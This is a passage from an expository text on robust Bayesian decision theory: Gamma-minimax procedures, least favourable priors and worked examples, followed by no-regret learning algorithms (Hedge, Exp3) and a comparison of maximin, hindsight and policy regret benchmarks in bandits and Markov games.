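Other classes specify the prior precisely for one part of θ and only loosely for another. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, consider a policy maker who has tested a policy in one population and must decide whether to adopt it in another. The experiment gives information about the effect μ in the first population, but not about how far the effect μ* in the second differs from μ. The policy maker is willing to assume a limit on that difference. For such cases the paper uses a class proposed by Giacomini and Kitagawa, which fixes one prior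 for μ and allows every prior for μ* given μ that respects the limit.

### Looking for a saddle point

Let H(π) be the lowest Bayes risk that any procedure achieves under π. For every prior π in Γ and every procedure δ,

H(π) ≤ V ≤ max { r(π′, δ) : π′ in Γ }

The first inequality holds because every procedure has a Bayes risk of at least H(π) under π, so its worst case over Γ cannot be lower. The second holds because V is the smallest worst case. If a prior and a procedure make the two ends equal, they form a *saddle point*. The prior is then least favourable, the procedure is Gamma-minimax, and neither the agent nor Nature can gain by changing its own choice alone.

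This suggests a way to solve a problem:

1. Write down H(π) and find the prior in Γ that maximises it.
2. List the procedures that are optimal against that prior.
3. Among them, find one whose Bayes risk is no higher under any other prior in Γ.
4. Check that the two ends of the inequality agree.

The first step is easier than it looks because H is concave. For a fixed procedure δ, r(π, δ) is linear in π, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Every local maximum of H is therefore a global maximum. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call H a generalised entropy because it measures how much the uncertainty in π harms the decision-maker.

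They also give conditions under which the search will succeed. If there are finitely many states, the losses are bounded, Γ is closed and convex, and the agent may randomise, then the largest H equals V. If the agent also has finitely many actions, a saddle point exists. With data, the "actions" in this theorem are the procedures, and there are finitely many deterministic ones whenever X and the original action set are finite. For infinite state spaces, Grünwald and Dawid need further conditions, for example that the loss is bounded above and semicontinuous in the state, and that the priors in Γ do not let probability escape to infinity. Even when the two values agree, a least favourable prior or an optimal procedure may fail to exist.

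### An example before any data

A machine part may be faulty (θ = 1) or sound (θ = 0), and the probability p of a fault lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Action a1 replaces the part, with a loss of 1 unit if it was sound. Action a0 leaves it in place, with a loss of 2 units if it was faulty. The loss is zero otherwise.

The expected loss is 1 − p for a1 and 2p for a0. Over the interval, the largest expected loss is 0.7 for a1, at p = 0.3, and 1.2 for a0, at p = 0.6. The best single action is therefore a1.

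The least favourable prior maximises H(p), which is the smaller of 1 − p and 2p. H(p) rises along 2p until the lines cross at p = 1/3, then falls along 1 − p. Since 1/3 is inside the interval, it is the least favourable prior, and H(1/3) = 2/3.

At p = 1/3, both actions lose 2/3, and so does every mixture of them, so the least favourable prior does not by itself determine what to do. Grünwald and Dawid point out the same difficulty with guessing a binary outcome. Against a fair coin every way of guessing is equally good, but only a fifty-fifty guess is also protected if the coin is biased. Suppose the agent plays a1 with probability w. Its expected loss is

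w(1 − p) + (1 − w)2p = w + (2 − 3w)p

The expected loss depends on p unless w = 2/3, when it equals 2/3 for every p. The worst expected loss of this mixture equals H(1/3), so replacing the part with probability 2/3 solves the problem. A rule like this, with the same expected loss under every prior in Γ, is an *equaliser*.

Randomising lowers the guarantee from 0.7 to 0.667 because a1 and a0 have different worst priors, which is also why it helped with the urn bets.

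Mixtures matter on Nature's side too. If Γ held only the values 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's best guarantee would still be 2/3. But H would be 0.6 at 0.3 and 0.4 at 0.6, so neither prior could be used to prove that 2/3 is the best possible. Including every value between them adds a prior that can, and leaves every worst case unchanged.

### The same example with a noisy test

Now suppose the agent can test the part. The signal is 1 for "faulty" and 0 for "sound", and it is right with probability 0.6 in either state. There are four deterministic procedures. Under "follow the signal", for example, the agent replaces a sound part when the test is wrong, so the risk is 0.4 × 1 when θ = 0. The agent leaves a faulty part in place when the test is wrong, so the risk is 0.4 × 2 when θ = 1. The Bayes risk of a procedure is (1 − p) times its risk when θ = 0 plus p times its risk when θ = 1.

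| Procedure | Risk if θ = 0 | Risk if θ = 1 | Bayes risk | Worst on [0.3, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0.70 |
| Follow the signal | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4p | 0.64 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6p | 0.96 |
| Always a0 | 0 | 2 | 2p | 1.20 |

H(p) is the lowest of the four Bayes risks. Always choosing a0 is best up to p = 1/4. Following the signal is then best until p = 3/7 (about 0.429), where 0.4 + 0.4p = 1 − p, and always choosing a1 is best after that. H reaches its maximum of 4/7 (about 0.571) at p = 3/7, which is the least favourable prior because it lies in the interval.

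Two procedures are optimal against it, following the signal and always playing a1. If the agent chooses "always a1" with probability w and otherwise follows the signal, its risks are

θ = 0: w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.6w

θ = 1: 0.8(1 − w)

These are equal when 1.4w = 0.4, so w = 2/7 and both risks are 4/7. Both procedures replace the part after signal 1 and differ only after signal 0, so the best plan is to replace the part after signal 1 and to replace it with probability 2/7 after signal 0.

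We can verify this by checking both sides of the inequality. At p = 3/7, the four procedures in the table lose 4/7, 4/7, 6/7 and 6/7, so no plan can lose less than 4/7 there. The chosen plan loses 4/7 whatever p is.

Bayes' rule shows why 3/7 is the hardest prior. If the prior is 3/7, signal 0 lowers the probability of a fault to exactly 1/3, where the two actions are equally good. Signal 1 raises it to 9/17, or about 0.53, where replacement is better. If p were slightly higher, the agent would do best to replace the part after either signal, and if it were slightly lower, to follow the signal.

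Linear programming gives the same answer. A plan's Bayes risk is linear in p, so its maximum over the interval is at an endpoint. The program therefore minimises a number v subject to the plan's Bayes risk being at most v at p = 0.3 and at p = 0.6.

### What the least favourable prior means

The least favourable prior was 1/3 without the test and 3/7 with it, although the agent had the same information about the part's history in both cases. Each number is the prior under which that particular decision is hardest, so neither should be read as the agent's belief.

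A different loss moves the peak of H again. Suppose the agent had to announce a probability of a fault, and its loss were the Brier score, the squared distance between the announced probabilities and the outcome. H(p) would then be 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −log of the probability given to what happens. H is then the Shannon entropy, which also peaks at 1/2, and the least favourable prior is the distribution of maximum entropy. Grünwald and Dawid trace this result to Topsøe in 1979 and extend it to other losses.

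Consider an example with a moment constraint, in which a quantity x is 0, 1 or 2 and the agent knows only that its mean is 10/7. The agent announces the probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which also have mean 10/7. Its logarithmic loss, in base 2, is log 7 − x, or about 2.81 − x bits. The expected loss is then 2.81 − 1.43 = 1.38 bits under every distribution with that mean, so the announcement is an equaliser. If x has the announced distribution, no other announcement has a lower expected loss. The announced distribution is therefore the least favourable one, and announcing it is Gamma-minimax.

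Some people see this as a justification for choosing a maximum entropy distribution. But Grünwald and Dawid note that Gamma-minimax has problems of its own, and they take no position on whether anyone should use either method.

### How the answer depends on the width of Γ

Since H is concave, the least favourable prior in an interval is the point where H peaks, if the interval contains that point, and otherwise the endpoint nearest to it. This solves the fault problem for any interval.

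| Range of p | Without the test | Worst loss | With the test | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a1 with probability 2/3 | 0.667 | a1 after 1; a1 with probability 2/7 after 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | a1 with probability 2/3 | 0.667 | a1 after 1; a1 with probability 2/7 after 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | a1 | 0.600 | a1 after 1; a1 with probability 2/7 after 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | a1 with probability 2/3 | 0.667 | Follow the signal | 0.560 |
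| 0.5 to 0.6 | a1 | 0.500 | a1 whatever the signal | 0.500 |

When the prior ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and there is no test, the least favourable prior is 0.4. The only best response to it is a1, so the agent no longer has a reason to randomise. When the prior ranges from 0.5 to 0.6, the test is worthless, because the probability of a fault is at least 1/3 even after signal 0, for every prior in the set.

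The first two rows are identical, so someone who knows that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 chooses the same plan, with the same guarantee, as someone who knows nothing about p. An agent that elicits Γ should therefore compare its solution with the plain minimax one. If they agree, either Γ is too wide or the elicited information is irrelevant to this decision.

When the least favourable prior is at an endpoint, that endpoint deserves scrutiny. Without the test, the guarantee on the range from 0.4 to 0.6 is 1 minus the lower limit, so an error of 0.05 in the limit changes the guarantee by 0.05. If the true p were 0.2, always replacing the part would lose 0.8 on average, more than the guaranteed 0.6, while the randomised rule would still lose 0.667. Narrowing Γ improved the guarantee by 0.067 but removed protection outside the new range.

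Data can also show that Γ is wrong. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic ask that a realistic prior predict observations that agree reasonably well with those seen, and one can apply the same test to each prior in Γ. In the example, a prior p implies that the signal is 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.2p, which runs from 0.46 to 0.52 over the set. Suppose the priors describe how often such parts fail, and 420 of 1,000 earlier parts gave signal 1. That count is about 2.5 standard deviations below the 460 expected at p = 0.3, the lowest prior in the set, and suggests that p is near 0.1. At p = 0.1, leaving every part in place would lose only 0.2 per part, while the Gamma-minimax plan loses 0.571.

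A more subjective check is to examine the least favourable prior. If nobody who supplied the information would find that prior credible, Γ is missing a constraint they could have stated.

### A classical case: the bounded normal mean

Suppose X is normally distributed with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and θ is known to lie between −m and m. The agent must estimate θ, and its loss is the squared error. Γ contains every prior on the interval, so this is also a minimax problem.

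Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, showed that when the interval is at most about two standard deviations wide, the least favourable prior puts probability one half on each end of it and none in between. Dou and van Eeden, in *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL*, give the exact limit as m ≈ 1.056742. The best response to this prior, and so the minimax estimator, is

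δ(X) = m tanh(mX)

For m = 1, this estimator has a risk of about 0.450 when θ is 1 or −1 and 0.394 when θ is 0, computed by numerical integration. Reporting X has a risk of 1 for every θ, and the best rule that multiplies X by a constant has a worst-case risk of 0.5. Knowing the bounds therefore cuts the worst-case risk by more than half, and multiplying X by a constant achieves most of that reduction.

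The limit on m shows why the verification step matters. For m = 2, the formula gives 2 tanh(2X), whose risk is about 0.27 at θ = ±2. But at θ = 0 the estimate is usually near 2 or −2, and the risk is about 2.5. The two-point prior is no longer least favourable, because Nature would do better to put some weight in the middle. For somewhat wider intervals, Casella and Strawderman give conditions under which a three-point prior is least favourable.

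The estimator doesn't randomise, even though it is minimax. Qiu and Luedtke note that when the loss is convex in the estimate, as squared error is, replacing a randomised estimate by its average never increases the risk. Randomising helped in the fault problem because there was no action halfway between replacing the part and leaving it.

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic add prior information to this problem to remove noise from signals. They split a signal into *wavelet coefficients*, which describe its detail at different scales and most of which are usually close to zero. Their Γ fixes a probability ε that a coefficient is exactly zero and lets the rest of the prior be any symmetric distribution on the interval that puts no additional probability at exactly zero. For m up to a limit m*, the least favourable prior has weight ε at zero and divides the rest equally between −m and m. The limit m*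 is 1.05674 at ε = 0, matching the older result, and grows to 2.28384 at ε = 0.5 and 3.10039 at ε = 0.99. It grows because the fixed weight at zero reduces the need for other weight in the middle of the interval.

The resulting rule shrinks small observations strongly. With ε = 0.9 and m = 2.5, it turns an observation of 1 into an estimate of 0.07 and an observation of 2.5 into 1.40. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic also plot rules for ε = 0.9 with m from 3 to 5, above the limit of 2.69942 for that ε. These rules are optimal against their three-point priors, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are Gamma-minimax. In applications, Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic estimate m from the data they want to clean, so the guarantee also depends on that estimate.

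### Solving larger problems by computer

Few problems have a formula for the answer, and finding an exact minimax solution is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues therefore accept a procedure whose worst-case risk is within ε of the minimum, where ε is now a tolerance. They start from a menu of I procedures, each with a risk between 0 and a known limit M, and give all of them equal weight. In each round, their algorithm finds the state that is worst for the current mixture and then lowers the weight of each procedure according to its risk in that state. The output is the average of the mixtures over all rounds. This is the Hedge algorithm from the theory of no-regret learning. It needs at most

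2M² ln(I) / ε²

rounds, rounded up.

They test it on the policy maker's problem. The experiment gives an estimate of the effect with a standard error of 1, and the true effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the experiment by up to 2. The loss is regret, the benefit forgone compared with the right decision, and they guard against every state instead of using a restricted Γ. The menu has 500 rules of the form "adopt the policy if the estimate exceeds c". With M = 2.5294 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds on a personal computer. Earlier work had shown that the exact minimax regret is 1. The algorithm's estimate was 1.0033, which is also an upper limit on the regret of the rule it found.

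That is much closer than the required tolerance, which was rather loose for this problem. Adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive has a worst-case regret of about 1.05, so this simple rule would also have met it.

The share of rounds in which each state was the worst is an approximate least favourable prior. Its H, computed over the menu, is a lower limit on V, and the current mixture's worst risk is an upper limit, so the user can stop once the gap between them is small enough. If H is instead computed over all possible procedures, the gap is the most that the restriction to a menu could have raised the worst risk.

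For small problems, an exact method is better. In the fault example with the test, if Nature chooses between the two endpoint priors and M is 1.2, the formula gives 39,926 rounds to come within 0.01 of the answer. The linear program for the same problem has two constraints on the loss and can be solved by hand. Hedge is more useful when the menu is large or there are infinitely many states, as long as it is easy to find the worst state for a given mixture. Aradillas and colleagues assume that this step is possible, and it may take the most computation.

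Qiu and Luedtke study infinite-dimensional models, such as those for predicting how many new species a further sample will contain. They replace the space of possible distributions with a finite grid, solve the Gamma-minimax problem on it, and then refine the grid. One of their solvers is *fictitious play*, in which the agent and Nature each respond to the average of the other's past choices. Another adjusts the parameters of a neural network that serves as the estimator, but is guaranteed only to approach a local optimum. They prove that, under certain conditions, the grid solutions approach a true Gamma-minimax procedure as the grid becomes finer.

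The theorem gives no stopping rule. Qiu and Luedtke stop when adding grid points hardly raises the worst Bayes risk of the current procedure, but they warn that this can happen far from the solution. For the bounded normal mean with m = 2, for example, the solution on a grid containing only −2 and 2 is 2 tanh(2X), with an apparent worst risk of 0.27. Adding a point very close to 2 hardly raises that figure, so the algorithm may stop, although the risk at zero is about 2.5. To make this less likely, Qiu and Luedtke draw new grid points by a random search that favours distributions that fit the prior information but give the current procedure a high risk.

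## Choosing the benchmark for regret: best action in hindsight or worst-case value

Hedge, the algorithm that Aradillas Fernández and colleagues used to compute worst-case decisions, comes from adversarial online learning. In each of T rounds, nature assigns an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1 to each of K actions, and the learner picks an action before seeing those losses. *Hindsight regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action under the losses nature actually assigned.

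### Hedge and Exp3

The learner has to randomise because nature can predict a deterministic learner's choices (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). In each round, nature can assign a loss of 1 to the action the learner is about to pick and 0 to the others. Over T rounds the learner loses T, while the best of the K actions loses at most T/K, because the losses of all K actions sum to T.

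Hedge, or *multiplicative weights*, starts by giving every action a weight of 1, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. It needs *full feedback*, meaning that the learner sees the losses of all K actions after each round. If action a had loss c_t(a) in round t, its new weight is

w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) · e^(−η c_t(a))

where η is a positive learning rate. Actions that keep losing fade quickly, but none ever disappears.

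To bound the regret, we follow the total weight W_t, which starts at K. Let L_t be the learner's expected loss in round t. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, implies that W_{t+1} ≤ W_t · e^(−ηL_t + η²/8). After T rounds, the total weight is therefore at most K · e^(−η ΣL_t + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best action, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that action's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

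ΣL_t − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals √(T ln K / 2). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round, whatever nature does.

In a bandit, the learner sees only the loss of the arm it picked. The algorithm *Exp3* runs the same update on estimated losses. The estimate for the chosen arm is its loss divided by the probability of picking it, and the estimate for every other arm is zero. If an arm has probability 0.1 and loss 0.6, its estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. This correction, called *importance weighting*, makes every estimate right on average, even for arms the learner rarely tries.

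However, noise in the estimates adds to the regret. The relevant term is the sum over arms of p_t(a) times the average squared estimate. For each arm this equals c_t(a)², which is at most 1, so the sum is at most K. The bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, which is √(2KT ln K) at the best η. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds this is 679, about six times the figure for full feedback.

Other algorithms remove the logarithm. Kosoy gives √(KT) as the exact order of the best possible regret with finitely many arms, the same as for stochastic bandits. Giving up the assumption of fixed distributions therefore barely increases the worst-case regret. But if the arms are stochastic and the best is clearly better than the rest, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, and adversarial bandits have no comparable bound.

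### No-regret play finds worst-case decisions

Suppose that a learner plays a mixture w_t of actions in round t, and that nature answers with the distribution P_t in a credal set that is worst for w_t. Let L(w, P) be the expected loss of mixture w under P, let R be the learner's hindsight regret, and let V be the minimax value, the smallest worst-case expected loss that any mixture can achieve. If w̄ is the average of the learner's mixtures over all T rounds, then for every P in the credal set

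L(w̄, P) = (1/T) Σ L(w_t, P)

 ≤ (1/T) Σ L(w_t, P_t)

 = (1/T) [ min_a Σ L(a, P_t) + R ]

 ≤ V + R/T

The first line holds because expected loss is linear in the mixture. The second holds because P_t was the worst distribution for w_t. The third is the definition of regret. The last holds because the minimax mixture loses at most V in every round, so at most TV in total, and the best single action over the whole sequence does at least as well as any fixed mixture. The worst-case loss of w̄ is therefore within R/T of the best possible. Slivkins proves the same result for finite games.

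The last two lines hold even if nature does not best-respond, so a no-regret learner's average loss is at most V + R/T against any nature restricted to the credal set. When nature best-responds, the average of its choices also approaches a least favourable prior, because the best action against that average loses (1/T) min_a Σ L(a, P_t), which the chain of inequalities shows is at least V − R/T. As T grows, both players' guarantees converge to V, which is one way to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem.

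In the machine-part example without the test, where the best guarantee was an expected loss of 2/3, losses run up to 2, so Hedge's bound doubles. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most

2 × √(ln 2 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012

The average mixture therefore loses at most about 0.678 in the worst case, while the best single action loses 0.7. (The formula of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, which has a looser constant, would give a gap of 0.024.)

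The actual run does better than the bound. Hedge starts by replacing the part with probability 1/2. While that probability is below 2/3, nature chooses the highest fault probability, p = 0.6, where replacing the part loses 0.4 and leaving it loses 1.2. Hedge shifts towards replacement and passes 2/3 after about 74 rounds. Nature then switches to the lowest fault probability, p = 0.3, where replacing the part loses 0.7 and leaving it loses 0.6. The difference between the two losses is 0.1 at p = 0.3 and 0.8 at p = 0.6, so eight rounds at 0.3 offset one round at 0.6. From then on nature chooses 0.6 in one round out of nine, and its average choice is (0.6 + 8 × 0.3)/9 = 1/3, the least favourable prior. Hedge's average probability of replacement ends within 0.001 of 2/3.

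### From hindsight regret to maximin regret

A learner in a robust bandit plays directly against nature and aims for a reward close to the maximin value of the true hypothesis. With finitely many arms, it can use Exp3 unchanged.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with loss equal to 1 minus reward. Let m_t(x) be the expected reward that arm x would give in round t, given the history so far. Nature sees the arm before it picks a distribution, but its policy already determines its response to each arm, so the K numbers m_t(x) are fixed before the learner chooses, as in an adversarial bandit.

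Let h be the true hypothesis and v_h(x) the lower expectation of reward for arm x. The maximin value V_h is the highest of these, and x* is the arm that attains it. Nature must choose from the credal set that h assigns to the arm, so m_t(x) is never below v_h(x). Hence

T·V_h − E[learner's total reward]

 ≤ E[Σ m_t(x*)] − E[learner's total reward]

 ≤ hindsight regret

Any bound on hindsight regret is therefore also a bound on maximin regret. Exp3's maximin regret is at most √(2KT ln K) whichever hypothesis is true, although Exp3 has no hypothesis class, never estimates a credal set, and needs to observe only rewards, not outcomes. For this reason, Kosoy leaves robust bandits with a bounded number of arms to adversarial methods and develops new algorithms for large or infinite sets of arms.

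The same argument applies to repeated zero-sum games in which the learner does not know the payoffs. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband proposed Game UCB, which keeps an optimistic estimate of every entry in the payoff table. If the learner has K actions and the opponent has B, Game UCB's regret bound is of order √(KBT), up to logarithms. According to Kosoy, an adversarial bandit algorithm achieves √(KT), which does not depend on B. When the opponent has 100 actions, this bound is ten times smaller. Yet Game UCB did better than Exp3 in many experiments, and its inventors had no theorem to explain this.

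Low maximin regret does not imply low hindsight regret. Even a deterministic learner can achieve low maximin regret, and Kosoy's policies are deterministic. Nature can put the bad outcome on whichever arm such a learner picks, but if the true hypothesis permits this on every arm, the maximin value is already low.

### Where the two benchmarks part

Suppose arm A has an expected reward in [0.4, 1] and arm B has one in [0.5, 0.6]. The lower expectations are 0.4 and 0.5, so B is the maximin arm, and the maximin benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 500. If the actual rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.55 for B in every round, the hindsight benchmark is 900. A learner that always plays B earns 550, which is 50 more than the maximin benchmark and 350 less than the hindsight benchmark.

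In this example, Exp3's expected regret with two arms and 1,000 rounds is at most 53, so it earns at least 847 on average. A designer therefore has little reason to aim for 500 when there are so few arms.

With infinitely many arms, a learner may be unable to get close to the hindsight benchmark. Suppose the arms are the numbers from 0 to 1, and one hidden arm pays 1 in every round while all the others pay 0. If nature draws the hidden arm uniformly at random, the learner has probability zero of ever finding it, because each failure rules out only one point. Over T rounds, the best arm in hindsight earns T and the learner earns nothing, so hindsight regret is T. Under the vacuous hypothesis that anything may happen, the maximin value is 0, so every learner has a maximin regret of zero.

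A narrower hypothesis makes the maximin benchmark more demanding. If the true hypothesis guarantees that some arm yields an average reward of at least 0.6, the learner must find an arm that does about as well.

Adversarial methods can also handle infinitely many arms if the rewards have enough structure. In an adversarial linear bandit, each arm is a vector, and the reward is a linear function of that vector, which nature may change every round. For D dimensions, Kosoy quotes a regret bound of order D√T, up to logarithmic factors. Robust bandits instead assume structure in the credal set. Her example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day and measures the resulting traffic. Drivers may abruptly switch roads when a light's duration passes a threshold, so the reward need not vary smoothly with the settings. A model might still fix the expected total number of trips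 out of a neighbourhood while leaving open how they divide between the beach and the cinema. The city can then learn the total and guard against the worst division.

### Long episodes and the exponential lower bound

Hindsight regret is a difficult benchmark even with finitely many choices when each round has many steps. In an episodic *Markov game*, two players move through a set of states for H steps, and their actions in each state determine the reward and the next state. A *policy* specifies how to act in every state, so the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

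Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that sees states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. They prove that for every H of at least 2 and every number of episodes T, some game forces a worst-case hindsight regret of order

min { √(2^H · T), T }

The games are small, with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. Regret grows in proportion to T until the number of episodes is of order 2^H, which is about a billion for H = 30.

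The proof builds a combination lock. Only one path through the states leads to the high reward, and the learner stays on it only by taking the right action at each of the H steps. A secret string of H bits, the same in every episode, determines the right actions. The opponent also relabels the states at random in each episode, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether it is still on the path. Its only useful information is the reward at the end. The problem is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each string. Since the string never changes, a single policy stays on the path in every episode, and hindsight regret compares the learner with that policy.

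If an opponent redrew the string in every episode, any policy would have one chance in 2^H of following the path. The minimax value of the game is therefore barely higher than the payoff for missing the path, and the learner can easily match it. Tian and colleagues measure regret against this value instead. They achieve regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, by running a separate Exp3-like learner in each state. Appel and Kosoy cite the lower bound as their reason for using maximin regret.

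The best policy in hindsight can also be an unreasonable target. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game with one state in which the opponent plays a random bit at each of H steps. The learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's final bit and 0 otherwise, so every learner earns 1/2 per episode on average. Suppose the comparison class includes policies that depend on the earlier bits. If the number of episodes T is less than 2^(H−2), most sequences of earlier bits occur only once, so a policy chosen in hindsight can match each of these sequences to the final bit that followed it. This policy averages at least 3/4 per episode, so the learner's regret is at least T/4. With H = 22, this bound holds for about a million episodes. The comparison policy is fitted to random bits and would have no advantage on new ones. The maximin value of the game is 1/2, which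 the learner attains by guessing at random.

### When nature reacts to the learner

Hindsight regret takes nature's choices as given. This makes sense for an *oblivious* nature, whose losses do not depend on the learner's earlier actions, but an *adaptive* nature responds to those actions. Slivkins mentions a website whose users get used to a new layout and then dislike the old one. If the site had kept the old layout, the users would have behaved differently, so their recorded behaviour does not show what the old layout would have earned.

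Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* for such cases. They write the loss in round t as f_t(x_1, …, x_t), a function of all the actions so far. If X_1, …, X_T are the learner's actions, its policy regret is

E[ Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The last term is the loss action y would have incurred if the learner had played it from the start and nature had reacted to that. Hindsight regret instead uses f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y), the loss from playing y in round t after the learner's actual history, so it ignores how nature would have reacted to earlier plays of y.

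A learner can have zero hindsight regret but large policy regret. Suppose it has two actions and the probability that it plays one of them, a, first is at least one half. Nature sets every loss after the first round to 1 if the learner began with a, and to 0 otherwise. Both actions have the same loss in every round, so hindsight regret is zero. But over 1,000 rounds the learner expects to lose about 500 or more, and it would have lost nothing by always playing the other action. Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends it to Markov games with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first policy.

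Exp3 is also weak against a nature that copies its calculations and gives each arm a loss equal to Exp3's current probability of playing it. Exp3 then drifts towards equal probabilities and loses about 1/K per round. A learner that stuck to one arm would lose far less, because nature's copy of Exp3 would soon give that arm a low probability, and therefore a low loss.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that hindsight regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent, and examines whether low policy regret implies low hindsight regret. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that it does not always. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

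| Learner over 1,000 rounds | Earnings | Hindsight regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |

The cooperator has high hindsight regret because defecting against the opponent's 1,000 cooperative moves would have yielded 5,000, but the opponent would never have made those moves against a defector.

Guarantees on policy regret become possible again if nature has a short memory. Suppose its losses depend only on the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues have the learner hold each action for a batch of τ rounds and then give the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were one round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous action. If the algorithm's hindsight regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

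τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer batches to learn from. For Exp3, the best balance is a batch length of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, batches are roughly 100 rounds long and policy regret is of order 10,000, compared with order 1,000 for ordinary bandit regret.

The maximin benchmark does not depend on what would have happened if the learner had played differently. A true hypothesis contains nature's response after every possible history, so an arm x played from the start would also have earned at least v_h(x) per round on average. The policy-regret benchmark, like the hindsight benchmark, is therefore never below the maximin benchmark. A learner can still achieve low maximin regret against an adaptive nature because the maximin benchmark is less demanding. In the example with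 two actions, a true hypothesis has to allow a loss of either 0 or 1 on both, so it guarantees no loss below 1 and the learner has no maximin regret.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst payoff is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Over 1,000 rounds, the maximin benchmark for single moves is therefore 1,000, and a learner that always defects meets it. To set a higher benchmark, a designer has to give the learner hypotheses about how the opponent reacts. Suppose each arm holds one move for ten rounds, and the hypothesis is that the opponent copies the learner's previous move. Cooperating for ten rounds then earns at least 27, because the opponent can defect only in the first round, while defecting may earn as little as 10. The maximin benchmark over 1,000 rounds rises to 2,700, and a learner has to cooperate to meet it.

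### The price of the weaker benchmark

Maximin regret guarantees less than regret against the best action in hindsight when nature is not hostile. Kosoy calls it the weaker notion and describes this as a trade-off for assuming less about rewards. Kosoy and Pathak also call it easier to compete with the worst-case value than with the best choice in hindsight. The gap between the two benchmarks depends on how wide the credal sets are. If each set contains one distribution, the benchmarks are equal on average, but with wide sets they can differ by almost the whole range of rewards.

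*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark between the hindsight benchmark and the worst-case value. Its *empirical Nash value* is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the policies it played there during the T episodes. This value is never below the ordinary minimax value, because the opponent has fewer options. If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical Nash value equals the hindsight benchmark. The definition also applies to arms A and B over 1,000 rounds, where B's reward is always 0.55.

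| What nature does on arm A | Best arm in hindsight | Empirical Nash value | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in every round | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| 0.9 in half the rounds, 0.5 in the rest | 700 | 550 | 500 |
| 0.4 in every round | 550 | 550 | 500 |

In the middle row, A's worst observed value is 0.5, so the empirical Nash value comes from B. Under this benchmark, the learner gets credit for caution only against behaviour that nature has shown.

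For Markov games with hidden opponent actions, Liu and colleagues achieve regret of order √T against the empirical Nash value when the opponent keeps the same policy, and of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. If the opponent changes policy L ≥ 1 times, the bound is of order √(LT), and the algorithm does not need to know L.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, closes the gap. It first shows why the earlier method could not do better. Suppose that a later state has a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average for that state never exceeds 0.01, so over those last episodes the decision-maker at the previous step receives estimates that add up to at most 100, although the real total is 10,000. The paper's new algorithm considers many complete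 tables of predicted future losses and learns which to rely on. Its regret is of order √T against any opponent, but the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states, so it cannot be run on a large game. Even a benchmark well below the best policy in hindsight can therefore be hard to reach efficiently.

The timing of nature's move also affects how strong a maximin guarantee is. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy let nature respond after seeing the learner's action, while in their own games both sides move at once. If nature sees the action first, randomising no longer helps in the machine-part example. The benchmark loss over 10,000 rounds is then 7,000 instead of 6,667, so a learner could meet the benchmark and still lose 333 more than the value of the simultaneous game. The difference disappears if each mixture of actions counts as an arm, which is how Kosoy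 represents such games, but the learner then has infinitely many arms.

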